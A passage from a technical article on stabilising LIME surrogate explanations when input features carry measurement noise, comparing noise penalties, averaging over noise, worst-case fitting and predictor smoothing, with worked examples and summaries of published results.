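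Reporting λ/P, where P is the sum of the closeness weights, makes values of λ more comparable across set-ups. The effect of this ratio still varies with the kernel width, so the user should also report the resulting R² and the share of each noisy weight that remains.

### Which fidelity measure to use

R² measures the surrogate's error relative to how much the predictor's output varies in the neighbourhood. Even at an R² of 0.9, the surrogate's typical error is √0.1, or 32%, of the standard deviation of the predictor's outputs. If the wine scores in a neighbourhood have a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error is 1.6 points, which could matter for a bottle near the acceptance line of 50.

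*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) instead reports the root-mean-square error, which is in the same units as the predictor's output. It also reports how much this error varies between inputs, which is good practice because an average can hide a few inputs with very poor surrogates. On diabetes and wine datasets, at the default kernel width, LIME's error was larger and varied more than that of HF-LIME, the paper's proposed method. The root-mean-square error is safer than R² where the predictor is almost flat, because R² then divides by a variance close to zero.

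GLIME uses a third measure, 1/(1 + mean squared error), computed on fresh samples at a stated distance from the input. It lies between 0 and 1 but depends on the units of the predictor's output, so scores aren't comparable across predictors with different output scales. In the two-feature example at λ = 1, the mean squared error is 2.25 and the score is 0.31. If we divide both the predictor's and the surrogate's outputs by 100, the score rises to 0.9998. When the output is a probability, a typical error of 0.1 still gives a score of 0.99.

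R² has a different weakness that matters particularly for the noise penalty. It can stay high even after the penalty has removed a feature. Suppose the predictor were x₁ + 3x₂ with the same noise on x₁. Deleting x₁ would lower R² only to 0.9, so a user who accepts any R² of at least 0.9 would accept an infinite λ.

The remedy is the same check that correlated neighbours call for, which is to compute R² on neighbours in which only the noisy feature changes. For a linear predictor and a surrogate with an intercept that fits their average output, this is

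1 − (1 − r)²

where r is the share of the original weight that remains. It is 0.75 when the penalty halves the weight and zero when it deletes the feature, however unimportant that feature is to the overall fit.

### A procedure for choosing λ

OptiLIME sets the lowest acceptable R² in advance (0.9 in its medical case study), then tunes the kernel width to find the most stable explanation that meets that threshold. The same approach works for tuning λ.

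1. Fix the kernel width, the centre of the neighbourhood and the value of σ for each feature. Decide whether the surrogate has an intercept. Changing any of these later changes the effect of λ.
2. Set a floor for R² and a smaller floor for the one-feature version. To base the first on a tolerable error, use 1 − (tolerable error / standard deviation of the outputs)². An error of 1 point and a standard deviation of 5 give a floor of 0.96.
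3. Draw the neighbours and run the predictor on them once. Fit the surrogate at a range of values of λ/P, such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
4. For each value, compute R², the one-feature R² and the noise in the surrogate's output, √(Σw_j²σ_j²). Plot this noise against R², and record the expected faithfulness distance as well.
5. Choose the largest λ that meets both floors. If a smaller one already reduces the noise enough for the purpose, take that instead.
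6. Draw fresh neighbours with a new seed, run the predictor on them, and compute both R² values again for the chosen surrogate.
7. Explain several noisy copies of the input at the chosen λ, with more than one seed per copy, to confirm that the attribution uncertainty has fallen by a useful amount.

The sweep takes little compute because every fit reuses the same predictor outputs. R² on the neighbours used for fitting never rises as λ increases, so the user can find the largest λ that meets the floor by bisection. The R version of LIME returns the surrogate's R², intercept, weights and output at the explained input, as R-universe's *Package 'lime'* documents. These outputs, together with f(x) and the values of σ, are enough to compute the distance too.

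In the original two-feature example, a floor of 0.9 gives λ = 0.5. The weight on x₁ falls from 3 to 2, the noise in the output falls by a third, and the expected faithfulness distance drops from 9 to 4. The one-feature R² is 0.89. A small penalty only slightly reduces fidelity here, with λ = 0.1 lowering the noise by 9% and R² by less than 0.01. Each further reduction in noise lowers fidelity more than the one before.

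The user should set the floors before looking at the explanations. The weights on x₁ and x₂ are equal at λ = 2, with x₁ ranked first below that value and x₂ above it. Someone who can choose λ after seeing the explanations can therefore choose which feature appears most important, and a company defending a contested decision might be tempted to do so.

Measuring R² on fresh neighbours matters most when the original sample is small. With ten equally weighted neighbours, five features and no penalty, a surrogate would reach an average R² of 0.56 on the original sample even if the predictor's outputs were random. With 5,000 neighbours and a wide kernel this inflation is negligible, but a narrow kernel can give all but a handful of neighbours almost no weight. R² can also be negative on fresh neighbours, which means that the surrogate does worse than a constant, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural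 Decision Trees* notes.

Sometimes the surrogate's R² is below the floor even at λ = 0. For the two wines that Gaudel and colleagues examined in detail, R² did not exceed about 0.6 at any kernel width. In such cases, using a different surrogate or giving no local linear explanation is better than switching to a relative floor, such as 0.05 below the unpenalised surrogate's R². A relative floor limits how much the penalty reduces R², but it does not improve the poor fit.

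A high R² is not conclusive evidence of fidelity either. The *LIME* page of the eli5 library's documentation warns that the neighbours may be too easy to fit, or that the kernel may be so narrow that the neighbourhood is too small to be interesting.

When a system explains many inputs, the user must also choose between tuning λ for each input and using a single value. Separate tuning keeps every explanation above the floors, but two wines with the same alcohol reading and slope could get different alcohol bars because their neighbourhoods differ in other ways. A single λ makes the bars easier to compare. One compromise is to use the largest λ at which, say, 95% of a test sample meets the floors, and to show the unpenalised explanation for any input that fails.

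### Signs of over-suppression

Several symptoms suggest that λ is too large:

- R² is close to zero, or all the weights are. Refitting with λ = 0 shows whether the penalty is responsible. A random forest's output is constant over small regions, so a narrow enough neighbourhood can give zero weights without any penalty.
- The intercept accounts for most of the output. In the two-feature example it rises from 0 to 2.4 at λ = 4, out of a total of 4. The surrogate's output at the explained point is still exactly right, so a check at that point alone would miss the problem.
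- The surrogate responds too weakly to a direct test. Change the noisy reading by one σ, run the predictor again, and compare the change in its output with w·σ. At λ = 4 the predictor's output changes by 3 and the surrogate's by 0.6.
- The weight on a well-measured feature changes markedly or switches sign as λ increases, which means that this feature is standing in for a noisy one.
- Inputs that the predictor treats differently get nearly identical explanations. If the network penalises extra alcohol in one wine and rewards it in another, but both alcohol bars have shrunk to almost nothing, the penalty has removed the difference that the inspector needed to see.

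## Averaging over the noise or fitting for the worst case

The main alternative to the noise penalty changes LIME's neighbourhood instead of its fit. The user draws the neighbours from the noise distribution, so that each one is a reading the instrument could plausibly have produced, and fits an ordinary surrogate with equal closeness weights and no penalty.

### The fitted weight is an average slope

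Take a single feature with recorded value x and normally distributed noise. Each neighbour a comes from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation σ, and the least-squares weight is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by σ². If p is the density of that distribution, its derivative is p′(a) = −(a − x)p(a)/σ², so

E[(a − x)f(a)] = −σ² ∫ f(a)p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a)p(a) da = σ²E[f′(a)]

The left-hand side is the covariance, and the middle step is integration by parts. Statisticians call this identity Stein's lemma. Dividing by σ² gives

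w = E[f′(a)]

so the weight is the predictor's slope averaged over the noise. With several features the weights are Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and they equal the average of the predictor's gradient.

The average slope can be very different from the slope at the reading. For f = x³ at x = 0 with σ = 1, the covariance between the noise a and f is E[a⁴] = 3 and the variance of the noise is 1, so the weight is 3, although the local slope is 0. Averaging the slope 3a² directly also gives 3. Readings more than two standard deviations out are about 5% of the draws but contribute about a quarter of this average. The surrogate's R² over the noise is 9/15, or 0.6.

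Both numbers describe the predictor correctly. A tiny change in the reading doesn't affect the output, but over the range of plausible readings, higher readings go with higher outputs, and the line that best fits this trend has a slope of 3.

For a linear predictor, the two slopes are the same. For example, if f = 3x₁ + x₂, averaging returns weights of exactly (3, 1), no matter how large the noise is or how correlated the errors are.

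Averaging gives the linear surrogate with the smallest gap to f(x + ε), the predictor's output for the noisy reading. It doesn't specifically reduce the gap to f(x), the output at the recorded input. In the linear example, that gap stays at 9, the same as without a penalty, and the attribution to x₁ varies as much as before. Averaging reduces only the variation that comes from changing weights.

The fit cannot give a weight to features measured without error, because they never vary among such neighbours. One solution is to draw the neighbours from a narrow ordinary neighbourhood, add the noise to each, and run the predictor on the result. Running the predictor on noisy neighbours is intended here, although it was a mistake when the aim was to reproduce the noise penalty.

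Combining the two methods achieves little. When the neighbours have the same covariance as the noise, the noise penalty divides every weight in the explanation by 1 + λ/P, where P is the sum of the closeness weights. The bars shrink but keep their proportions.

### Continuous LIME and SmoothGrad

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues proved the result above for a method they call continuous LIME, or C-LIME. It draws neighbours from a normal distribution around the input, weights them equally and drops the ridge term. SmoothGrad averages the predictor's slopes over the same draws, so the two methods converge to the same explanation as the number of draws grows. Unlike SmoothGrad, C-LIME needs only the predictor's outputs.

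The theorem needs a condition on the predictor but states none. Suppose the predictor's output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and is flat elsewhere. Its slope is zero at every sampled point, so SmoothGrad returns 0. C-LIME returns 0.4/σ at the jump, because higher inputs go with higher outputs. The outputs of decision trees and random forests change only in such jumps, so for these models the user should fit a surrogate rather than average slopes.

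Agarwal and colleagues also state that if the predictor's slope never exceeds G in size, the averaged explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit change in the input. This bound tightens as σ grows and doesn't depend on the number of features. The scaling with 1/σ is right, but the constant is too small because one step of the proof omits a factor of two. For example, the slope of |x| never exceeds 1 in size, but near zero its averaged slope changes at a rate of 0.8/σ, above the stated limit of 0.5/σ. Restoring the missing factor gives a bound of G/σ.

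Even under the corrected bound, an error of one σ can change a weight by about three quarters of G if it moves the reading across a sharp peak.

The experiments used small neural networks trained on simulated data, on the accounts of 10,503 Polish companies and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. With features in standard-deviation units and a neighbourhood width of 1, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations after about 100 draws, far fewer than the theory requires. To test stability, Agarwal and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input ten times and recorded the largest change in the explanation. This change approached zero as the number of draws grew. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 draws and ended slightly more stable than C-LIME.

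Narrower neighbourhoods needed fewer draws to become stable. This does not contradict the bound, which describes the worst possible predictor with unlimited draws. These networks were smooth, so their outputs were almost planar over a small region, which left little sampling error. A random forest would probably need more draws in a narrow neighbourhood, which may contain only one or two of its jumps. Both methods also converged more slowly for a bankruptcy network with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

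### Neighbourhood width as a hidden regulariser

The standard LIME package also averages slopes, though its documentation describes the kernel width ν only in terms of locality. For a wine with average readings, the neighbours remain normally distributed after the closeness weighting, and each feature has a variance of ν²/(1 + ν²) in standard-deviation units. By Stein's lemma, the surrogate's slopes are therefore the model's slopes averaged over this distribution. With five columns and the default ν, the standard deviation is 0.86, so the surrogate already averages over a wide range before anyone adds a penalty.

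Most instruments are more precise than that. If the noise in the alcohol reading has a σ of 0.3 standard deviations, drawing samples from that noise makes the neighbourhood almost two thirds narrower than the default. The surrogate then describes the plausible readings more faithfully, but its weights may be less stable.

To see the effect of width, suppose the predicted score rises by 2 for each percentage point of alcohol up to 14% and falls by 2 for each point above that. The instrument reads 14.3%, and the neighbours come from a normal distribution centred on the reading.

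| Width (percentage points) | Weight at 14.3% | Fastest change in the weight, per point of alcohol | R² on the neighbours at 14.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.99 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −1.37 | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | −0.77 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | −0.39 | 1.3 | 0.10 |

Widening the neighbourhood shrinks and stabilises the weight, much as a penalty would, but lowers fidelity. If σ is 0.6 points, averaging over the noise gives the third row. A reading of 13.7% would get a weight of +0.77, so the weights for the two readings would differ by about 1.5 instead of 4. But an R² of 0.33 means no straight line describes the predictor well over the plausible readings. The inspector would learn more from an explanation that the score peaks near 14%.

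Changing the kernel width can also change the sign of a weight without the user seeing any such peak. Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature in a wine dataset whose weight switched sign as they widened the kernel. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default width satisfactory. They also state that all the weights of binned LIME go to zero as the width approaches zero, even without a ridge term. But their formula for a linear predictor does not depend on the width, so the zeros in their experiments more likely come from the default ridge term, which they had left on.

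*Green LIME* (2025) says it is difficult, if not impossible, to specify a reasonable neighbourhood width when the shape of the predictor is unclear. Input noise at least provides a reference point, because an explanation fitted on a neighbourhood much narrower than σ describes the predictor around a recorded value that may not be the feature's true value.

*OptiLIME* searches for the kernel width that brings R² closest to its target. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new width to try based on the results so far. In the medical case study, the predictor estimated the risk of death over twenty years from 79 features, and the search took about two minutes per person on a laptop. An extra year of age added 3.56 to the predicted risk score of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the target and was less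 stable.

The search relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens, which it did on a toy problem with one feature. If R² first rises and then falls, two widths can meet the target, and the wider one is better. The stability that *OptiLIME* reports is agreement between repeated runs, so the chosen width may have little to do with the instrument's noise. In the alcohol example, a target R² of 0.9 leads to a width of about 0.2 points, a third of σ. The surrogate fits well within 0.2 points of a reading that could easily be off by 0.6.

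Very narrow kernels fail for another reason. In the wine example where ordinary LIME gave every feature a weight of zero, Gaudel and colleagues found that nearly all the closeness weight fell on the explained wine. The surrogate was a constant because a constant fits a single point perfectly.

Their remedy, *S-LIME*, draws the neighbours at the chosen width and weights them equally. For tabular data, this is C-LIME with a limit on the number of features. For images, S-LIME fades each patch part of the way to black instead of removing it. As the width shrinks, the explanation's coefficients approach the predictor's local slopes instead of zero.

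Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods at the width that gave each its highest R². On diabetes data, with a small neural network as the predictor, R² was 0.97 for *S-LIME* and 0.72 for LIME. On criminal records, it was 0.79 for *S-LIME* and 0.31 for LIME. With a logistic regression on the criminal records, *S-LIME* found all the features the predictor used, and LIME found about half. For random forests and decision trees, whose outputs are flat over small regions, the methods were about equal.

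These scores don't measure how well the surrogates would fit over the range of the noise. Any smooth predictor is nearly linear at a small enough width, so a method that still works at small widths can reach a high R² by fitting a smaller region. For a neural network classifying star brightness curves, the best width also ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02 across the three inputs shown.

*GLIME*, which treats LIME, SmoothGrad and several other methods as choices of sampling distribution, found that a surrogate's fidelity was highest at a distance from the input greater than the standard deviation of the samples. This is probably an effect of dimension. With d features, a typical sample lies about √d standard deviations from the input, so a user who wants a surrogate for a given radius can divide that radius by √d to get the standard deviation.

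### Smoothing the predictor first

Jobson, in *Want robust explanations?* (2022), proposes smoothing the predictor before running LIME. For each neighbour, the method makes 100 copies with normally distributed noise added, runs the predictor on each copy and averages the outputs. LIME then fits its surrogate to these averages. Jobson reasons that LIME's explanations are unstable because the predictor's outputs change abruptly between nearby inputs.

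Jobson tested this on a random forest that predicts Boston house prices from 12 features, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and explanations limited to three features. The stability score is like the local Lipschitz score, but it compares each house with all the others and averages the results. The score fell from 2.78 to 2.60, an improvement of about 6%. Jobson presents the result as preliminary. Without an estimate of run-to-run variation, it is hard to tell whether such a small difference would recur. The test did not measure fidelity.

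Stein's lemma suggests why the gain was small. If the neighbours have standard deviation s and the smoothing noise has standard deviation δ, the surrogate's weights are slopes averaged over noise with standard deviation √(s² + δ²). For 12 continuous features in standard-deviation units, the default neighbourhood has an s of about 0.93, and smoothing with δ = 0.1 raises the combined standard deviation to about 0.94. A slightly wider neighbourhood would have the same effect on the expected weights without multiplying the number of predictor calls by 100.

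Smoothing also brings the predictor's outputs closer to a straight line, so the surrogate has less sampling variance and a higher R². But this R² measures fidelity to the smoothed predictor. The user should recompute it with the original predictor's outputs, because the decision depends on those.

### Fitting for the worst case

Averaging requires a noise distribution. Sometimes the user knows only a limit on how far off a reading can be, or suspects that the instrument has a bias of unknown size. The user can then fit a surrogate to stay close to the predictor under the worst error within that limit.

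Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, introduced a method of this kind called ROPE. It chooses the surrogate g that minimises

E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ]

where ℓ measures disagreement, δ is a shift of the input and Δ is the set of allowed shifts. The expectation runs over the data, because ROPE explains a predictor's behaviour over a whole population or a cluster of it. The surrogate and the predictor both receive the shifted input, so this loss, like averaging, takes f(x + ε) as its target. A linear predictor therefore keeps its exact weights.

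The aim is to allow shifts in at most s₀ features, each of size at most δ_max. That set is awkward to search, so ROPE replaces it with

Δ(s₀, δ_max) = {δ : Σ|δ_j| ≤ s₀ and |δ_j| ≤ δ_max for every j}

The new set contains all the intended shifts when δ_max is at most 1. For larger values it leaves some out, so the first limit should be s₀·δ_max. For measurement error, the natural choice is a separate limit for each feature, such as 2σ_j.

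ROPE fits linear surrogates by gradient descent. At each step it finds the worst shift under a linear approximation of the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that shift. Finding the shift this way requires the predictor's gradients. For rule-based surrogates, ROPE instead samples several shifts and uses the worst of them. Someone who can only query the predictor could do the same for a linear surrogate.

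ROPE's original goal was a surrogate whose loss stays low when the same δ shifts the whole dataset, as when an instrument reads too high or too low by a constant amount. The noise penalty cannot handle this kind of error. Because finding such a surrogate is hard, ROPE lets each input have its own worst shift, which gives an upper bound on the loss from a shared shift. The result is cautious because it guards against many separate errors when there may be only one.

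Worst-case fitting also guards against crediting the wrong feature, as happened earlier with correlated neighbours, because the allowed shifts include changes to one feature alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues proved that if the average worst-case error is at most e, then when a single feature changes within the limit, the resulting changes in the surrogate's and the predictor's outputs differ by at most 2e on average.

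The weights can depend heavily on the limit k. For f = x³ at 0 with σ = 1, the line with the smallest worst-case error over readings within k standard deviations has a slope of 3k²/4, which is 0.75 for k = 1, 3 for k = 2 and 6.75 for k = 3. The averaged surrogate has a slope of 3, the same as the worst-case line at k = 2. At k = 3, the worst-case line's largest error is 6.75, compared with 18 for the averaged surrogate, but the steeper line fits ordinary readings near zero much worse.

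Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three datasets, covering about 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each dataset came from two places, such as two states. They built explanations of a five-layer neural network on data from one place and measured fidelity in both. Fidelity here is the share of inputs for which the explanation and the network predict the same class.

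| Explanation | Bail, before and after the shift | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression per cluster | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| ROPE, one set of rules per cluster | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

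The single logistic regression lost almost no fidelity after the shift, but only because its fidelity was already low. It was still no better than LIME on any dataset. A small drop in fidelity is therefore a poor sign of quality unless the initial fidelity is high. The versions with one surrogate per cluster were at least as faithful as LIME before the shift and clearly more faithful after it.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the worst-case loss. LIME fitted its surrogates around a few representative inputs, and the test applied each surrogate to every input nearest to its representative. ROPE fitted its surrogates to whole clusters, which suits this test better. A comparison with ordinary logistic regressions fitted to the same clusters would have shown how much the worst-case loss contributed.

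Lakkaraju and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, with noise that is closer to measurement error. They added normally distributed noise to 5,000 artificial data points and rebuilt the explanations. ROPE's explanations resembled their originals 18% to 21% more closely than the other methods' did.

### Neighbours on which the predictor is unreliable

All these methods run the predictor on synthetic inputs, where its outputs may be poor. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) studied this problem for classifiers in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. For example, about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. They found that classifiers became badly miscalibrated when an explanation method replaced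 features with their average, blacked out parts of an image or blurred them. For tabular data, the calibration error generally grew with the share of features replaced. For one image classifier, ResNet50, it was largest when only a few parts of the image were missing.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant chosen using unaltered inputs sometimes made calibration worse. For the image classifier ViT with blacked-out regions, the largest calibration error rose from 0.26 to 0.31. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, uses a different constant for each of ten levels of alteration, and reduced this error to 0.008. It needed only 200 labelled inputs, with ten altered copies of each at every level.

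Recalibration also improved the explanations. Under small changes to the image, LIME's explanations of four classifiers changed 12% to 23% less on average when LIME blacked out regions, and 9% to 13% less when it blurred them. In a test with Shapley values on electricity data, Decker and colleagues removed the three top-ranked features and retrained the classifier. The loss rose by 33% with the recalibrated ranking and by 24% with the original one, so the features ranked highest after recalibration were more useful to the classifier.

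The paper also gives a theoretical limit on how far miscalibration can distort an explanation, but the limit is too loose to be informative. At 95% confidence, one of its terms is about 4.9 regardless of calibration, while the squared difference between two attributions that lie between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 4.

Recalibration raises the same fidelity question as smoothing. ReCalX never changes which class has the highest probability for a given input, but it changes the probabilities themselves, and by different amounts for different neighbours. The surrogate then describes the corrected probabilities. If a bank refuses loans whenever the original probability of default exceeds 20%, an explanation of that refusal should use the original probabilities, even if they are badly calibrated.

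Decker and colleagues did not test measurement noise, which alters an input less than deleting a feature does. Neighbours drawn from the noise stay close to a real reading, so the predictor is probably more reliable on them than on LIME's default neighbours, some of which describe impossible wines. This favours averaging. ReCalX groups neighbours by the share of features replaced, but continuous neighbours change every feature at once, so the user would have to group them by distance from the input instead.

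### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on which output the surrogate should match and how much the user knows about the error. Fitting a surrogate to draws from the noise and checking its R² is a quick first step, because it shows whether any linear explanation can describe the plausible readings. When several readings must get similar weights, Property Optimized Explanations and related joint fits are an option.

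| Situation | Method | Cost in fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation of the original output should still hold after a new measurement, and some features are much noisier than others | Noise penalty | Weights on noisy features understate the predictor's slope, even if the predictor is linear |
| The reader wants to know how the predictor responds across the plausible readings, and σ is known | Average over the noise | No linear surrogate fits those readings better, but the slope at the recorded value can disappear |
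| Only a limit on the error is known, or the instrument may have a constant bias | Fit for the worst case | Typical readings get a poorer fit, and the weights depend on the limit |
| The predictor is almost linear across the plausible readings | Ordinary surrogate, with the attribution uncertainty shown | Very little |
| R² is low on draws from the noise | A curved or rule-based surrogate, or no local explanation | A linear surrogate would mislead with any of the three methods |

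## When stability costs faithfulness, and when changing the model avoids it

All the methods so far leave the predictor as it is, and the predictor limits how stable a faithful explanation can be. Let s and s′ be the lists of its slopes at two readings of the same wine. If the user reports one list of weights w for both readings, the triangle inequality gives

‖w − s‖ + ‖w − s′‖ ≥ ‖s − s′‖

At least one of the two explanations is therefore wrong by at least half the difference between the slopes. In the earlier example, the predicted score peaks at 14% alcohol, with a slope of 2 below the peak and −2 above it. The slopes at 13.9% and 14.1% differ by 4, so a shared weight must be off by at least 2 for one of these readings, an error as large as the slope itself. If the two explanations may differ by up to c, their errors still add up to at least ‖s − s′‖ − c.

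When the slopes are equal, as they are for a linear predictor, the right-hand side is zero and stability doesn't conflict with faithfulness. The two also don't conflict over variation that the predictor doesn't cause. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) links the stability of explanations to the predictor's curvature, but notes that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the predictor does. LIME's random neighbours and bin edges both cause this extra variation, which a user can remove without losing any faithfulness.

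### Robust predictors and smoothed predictors

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that the robustness of a predictor determines the robustness of its explanations, where robust means changing little under small changes to the input. A robust predictor therefore has robust explanations without any smoothing. They also proved that composing a non-robust predictor with a kernel, which amounts to averaging its outputs over nearby inputs, makes its explanations strictly more robust. However, the explanations may become less faithful. They proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, and their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures agreed with the theory.

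A one-feature classifier shows why averaging works. Its output is a probability, so it stays between 0 and 1. After averaging over normal noise with standard deviation δ, the slope of the output can change by at most about 0.48/δ² per unit of input, however abruptly the original output jumps. Predictors with unbounded outputs, such as eˣ in the tests of SmoothGrad described earlier, have no such limit, so a general guarantee needs some condition on the predictor.

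Averaging makes explanations of the sine functions in the same tests more stable but less faithful, because it understates the functions' slopes. Tan and Tian say that their argument holds for any model, but explanations of a linear predictor stay just as faithful, because averaging doesn't change its slopes.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, avoid sorting predictors into robust and non-robust. They consider pairs of inputs from the data that lie within a distance r of each other. A predictor is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if, for a share of at least 1 − α of these pairs, its outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The astuteness of an explanation method is the share of pairs whose explanations differ by at most c times that distance. Khan and colleagues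 proved that SHAP then has an astuteness of at least 1 − β for

c = 2 · d^(1/p) · L

where d is the number of features and p is the type of distance, with p = 2 for ordinary straight-line distance.

The proof relies on a SHAP attribution being a weighted average of differences between the predictor's output with a feature and its output without it. When the input moves, each of the two outputs changes by at most L times the distance, so the attribution changes by at most twice that. Combining d attributions into one distance multiplies the bound by d^(1/p). The guarantee uses β rather than α because SHAP also runs the predictor on inputs with some features set to zero, where it may be less smooth. β is at least as large as α, and the two are nearly equal when such inputs are very rare in the data.

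The bound is loose. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, L is √10 and c is about 8.9, but the SHAP attributions never change by more than 3 per unit of distance. Khan and colleagues proved similar bounds for RISE, which averages the effect of a feature's presence, and for methods that remove one feature at a time. In their experiments, smoother predictors had more astute explanations.

These theorems do not cover LIME, and their reasoning doesn't apply to its weights. SHAP attributions are differences between outputs, so a limit on the predictor's slope is enough to keep them stable. LIME's weights approximate the slopes themselves, and in a narrow neighbourhood only a limit on the curvature keeps those stable. For example, the slope of f(x) = |x| never exceeds 1 in size, but it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. High astuteness is also not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same explanation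 for every input would score 1.

### When smoothing improves both measures

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the right amount of smoothing can make explanations both more stable and more faithful. Their measure of unfaithfulness is infidelity,

E[(w·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input, f(x) − f(x − I) is its actual effect on the output, and w·I is the effect that the explanation implies. The user chooses the distribution of I. The explanation with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to the neighbours x − I, with the line forced through the predictor's output at x. Apart from that constraint, this is LIME with equal closeness weights and no penalty. If I has the distribution of the input noise, infidelity measures how well the explanation describes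 the plausible readings.

Yeh and colleagues measure instability by max-sensitivity, the largest distance between the explanation of x and the explanation of any input within a radius r of x. A constant explanation has a max-sensitivity of zero, so they do not treat low sensitivity as a goal in itself.

Smoothing here means averaging the explanations of inputs near x. Yeh and colleagues proved that the smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations around x. That average can exceed the original explanation's max-sensitivity at x. In the example above, the slope is 2 throughout a small region around 13.5% alcohol, so the max-sensitivity there is zero. Averaging over a wide region includes wines beyond the peak, so the smoothed slope varies with the alcohol reading.

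For infidelity, they proved that

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original explanations around x

Both constants depend on the errors that explanations of nearby inputs z make when used to estimate the effect of I at x. Each constant is the largest value of a ratio over all inputs x. For C₁, the ratio is the average squared difference between the effect of I at z and its effect at x, divided by the average squared error. It is small when the predictor responds to I in much the same way at all the nearby inputs, even though their explanations differ. For C₂, the ratio is the square of the average error divided by the average squared error. It never exceeds 1, and it is small when the errors have opposite signs and cancel.

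The theorem as printed requires C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. The bound guarantees an improvement when C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁, which is 0.8 for C₁ = 0.01.

Yeh and colleagues give an example with two features, a and b, where smoothing helps. The predictor rises on average by half a unit for each unit of either feature, but its slopes alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in strips one unit wide. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the slopes are (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. Averaging over a large region gives slopes close to (0.5, 0.5) everywhere.

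| Increase in b from 11.9 | Actual change in output | Change implied by the slope at the point | Change implied by the averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For changes of 4, the predictor's output changes by the same amount at every input, so C₁ is zero. The nearby slopes imply a change of either 0 or 4, and these errors cancel, so C₂ is also zero and smoothing removes the infidelity. For changes of 0.05, C₁ is close to 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. Smoothing makes the explanation less faithful in this case because the slope at the point was already correct.

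The two sets of results are compatible because smoothing discards the predictor's response to small changes but can better describe its response to large ones. For input noise, σ determines which size of change matters. If b has a σ of 0.05, the local slope describes the plausible readings and a wide average misreports them, but if σ is 4, the average is more useful to the inspector.

Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over 200 nearby inputs. For the slopes of a network that recognises handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For photographs, they multiplied the slopes by the pixel values, and the gains were less consistent. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. On ImageNet, max-sensitivity halved but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Yeh and colleagues rescaled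 every explanation to the same length before measuring sensitivity, and to its best-fitting scale before measuring infidelity, so shrinkage can't account for the gains. For the same reason, these scores would not show that a penalty had made all the weights too small.

A small study suggests that explanations with lower infidelity help people tell what a classifier relies on, but not that smoothing lowers infidelity enough to help. Sixteen participants saw explanations of two classifiers, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on its caption, and had to say which input the classifier was using. They were right 47% of the time with plain slopes and 50% with smoothed slopes, no better than guessing, but 88% of the time with the explanation that minimises infidelity.

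### Changing the predictor

If the predictor's curvature never exceeds L, its gradient at x has an infidelity of at most (L²/4)·E[‖I‖⁴] and a max-sensitivity of at most L·r. Yeh and colleagues give L²/2 in the first bound, which is valid but looser. Making the predictor less curved lowers both bounds, so greater stability no longer requires less faithfulness.

Yeh and colleagues reduced the curvature by adversarial training, which trains a network on the small input changes that harm it most. For the digit network, the max-sensitivity of the slopes fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and the infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Infidelity may have fallen partly because the new network's outputs vary less. R² divides by that variation, so it would show whether the explanations fit better. The benefit may also not extend to larger problems. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found that adversarially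 trained models had more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones.

#### The regularised wine network

Wang and colleagues aim at noisy features specifically. They train the network to minimise

Σ (ℒ(f(x), y) + λ‖σ∘ω(x)‖²)

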